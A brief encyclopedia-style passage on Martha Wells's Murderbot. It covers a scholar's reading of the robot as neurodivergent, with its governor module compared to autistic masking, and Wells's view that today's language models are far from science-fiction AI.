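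Anderson (2024), in *I Don't Want to Be Human*, describes how some of Wells's readers identified Murderbot as neurodivergent, and how Wells initially resisted the idea but later acknowledged a neurodivergent identity of her own. Anderson compares the robot's "governor module", which controls its behaviour, with masking, the effort many autistic people make to hide their traits.

Bushwick and Wells also talked about labour, gender and stories about robots and AI. In a separate Scientific American article, *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, Wells says that today's language models have very little in common with the thinking machines of science fiction. She worries more that technology companies would enslave a sentient machine to increase their profits than that it would take over the world, as many people fear.
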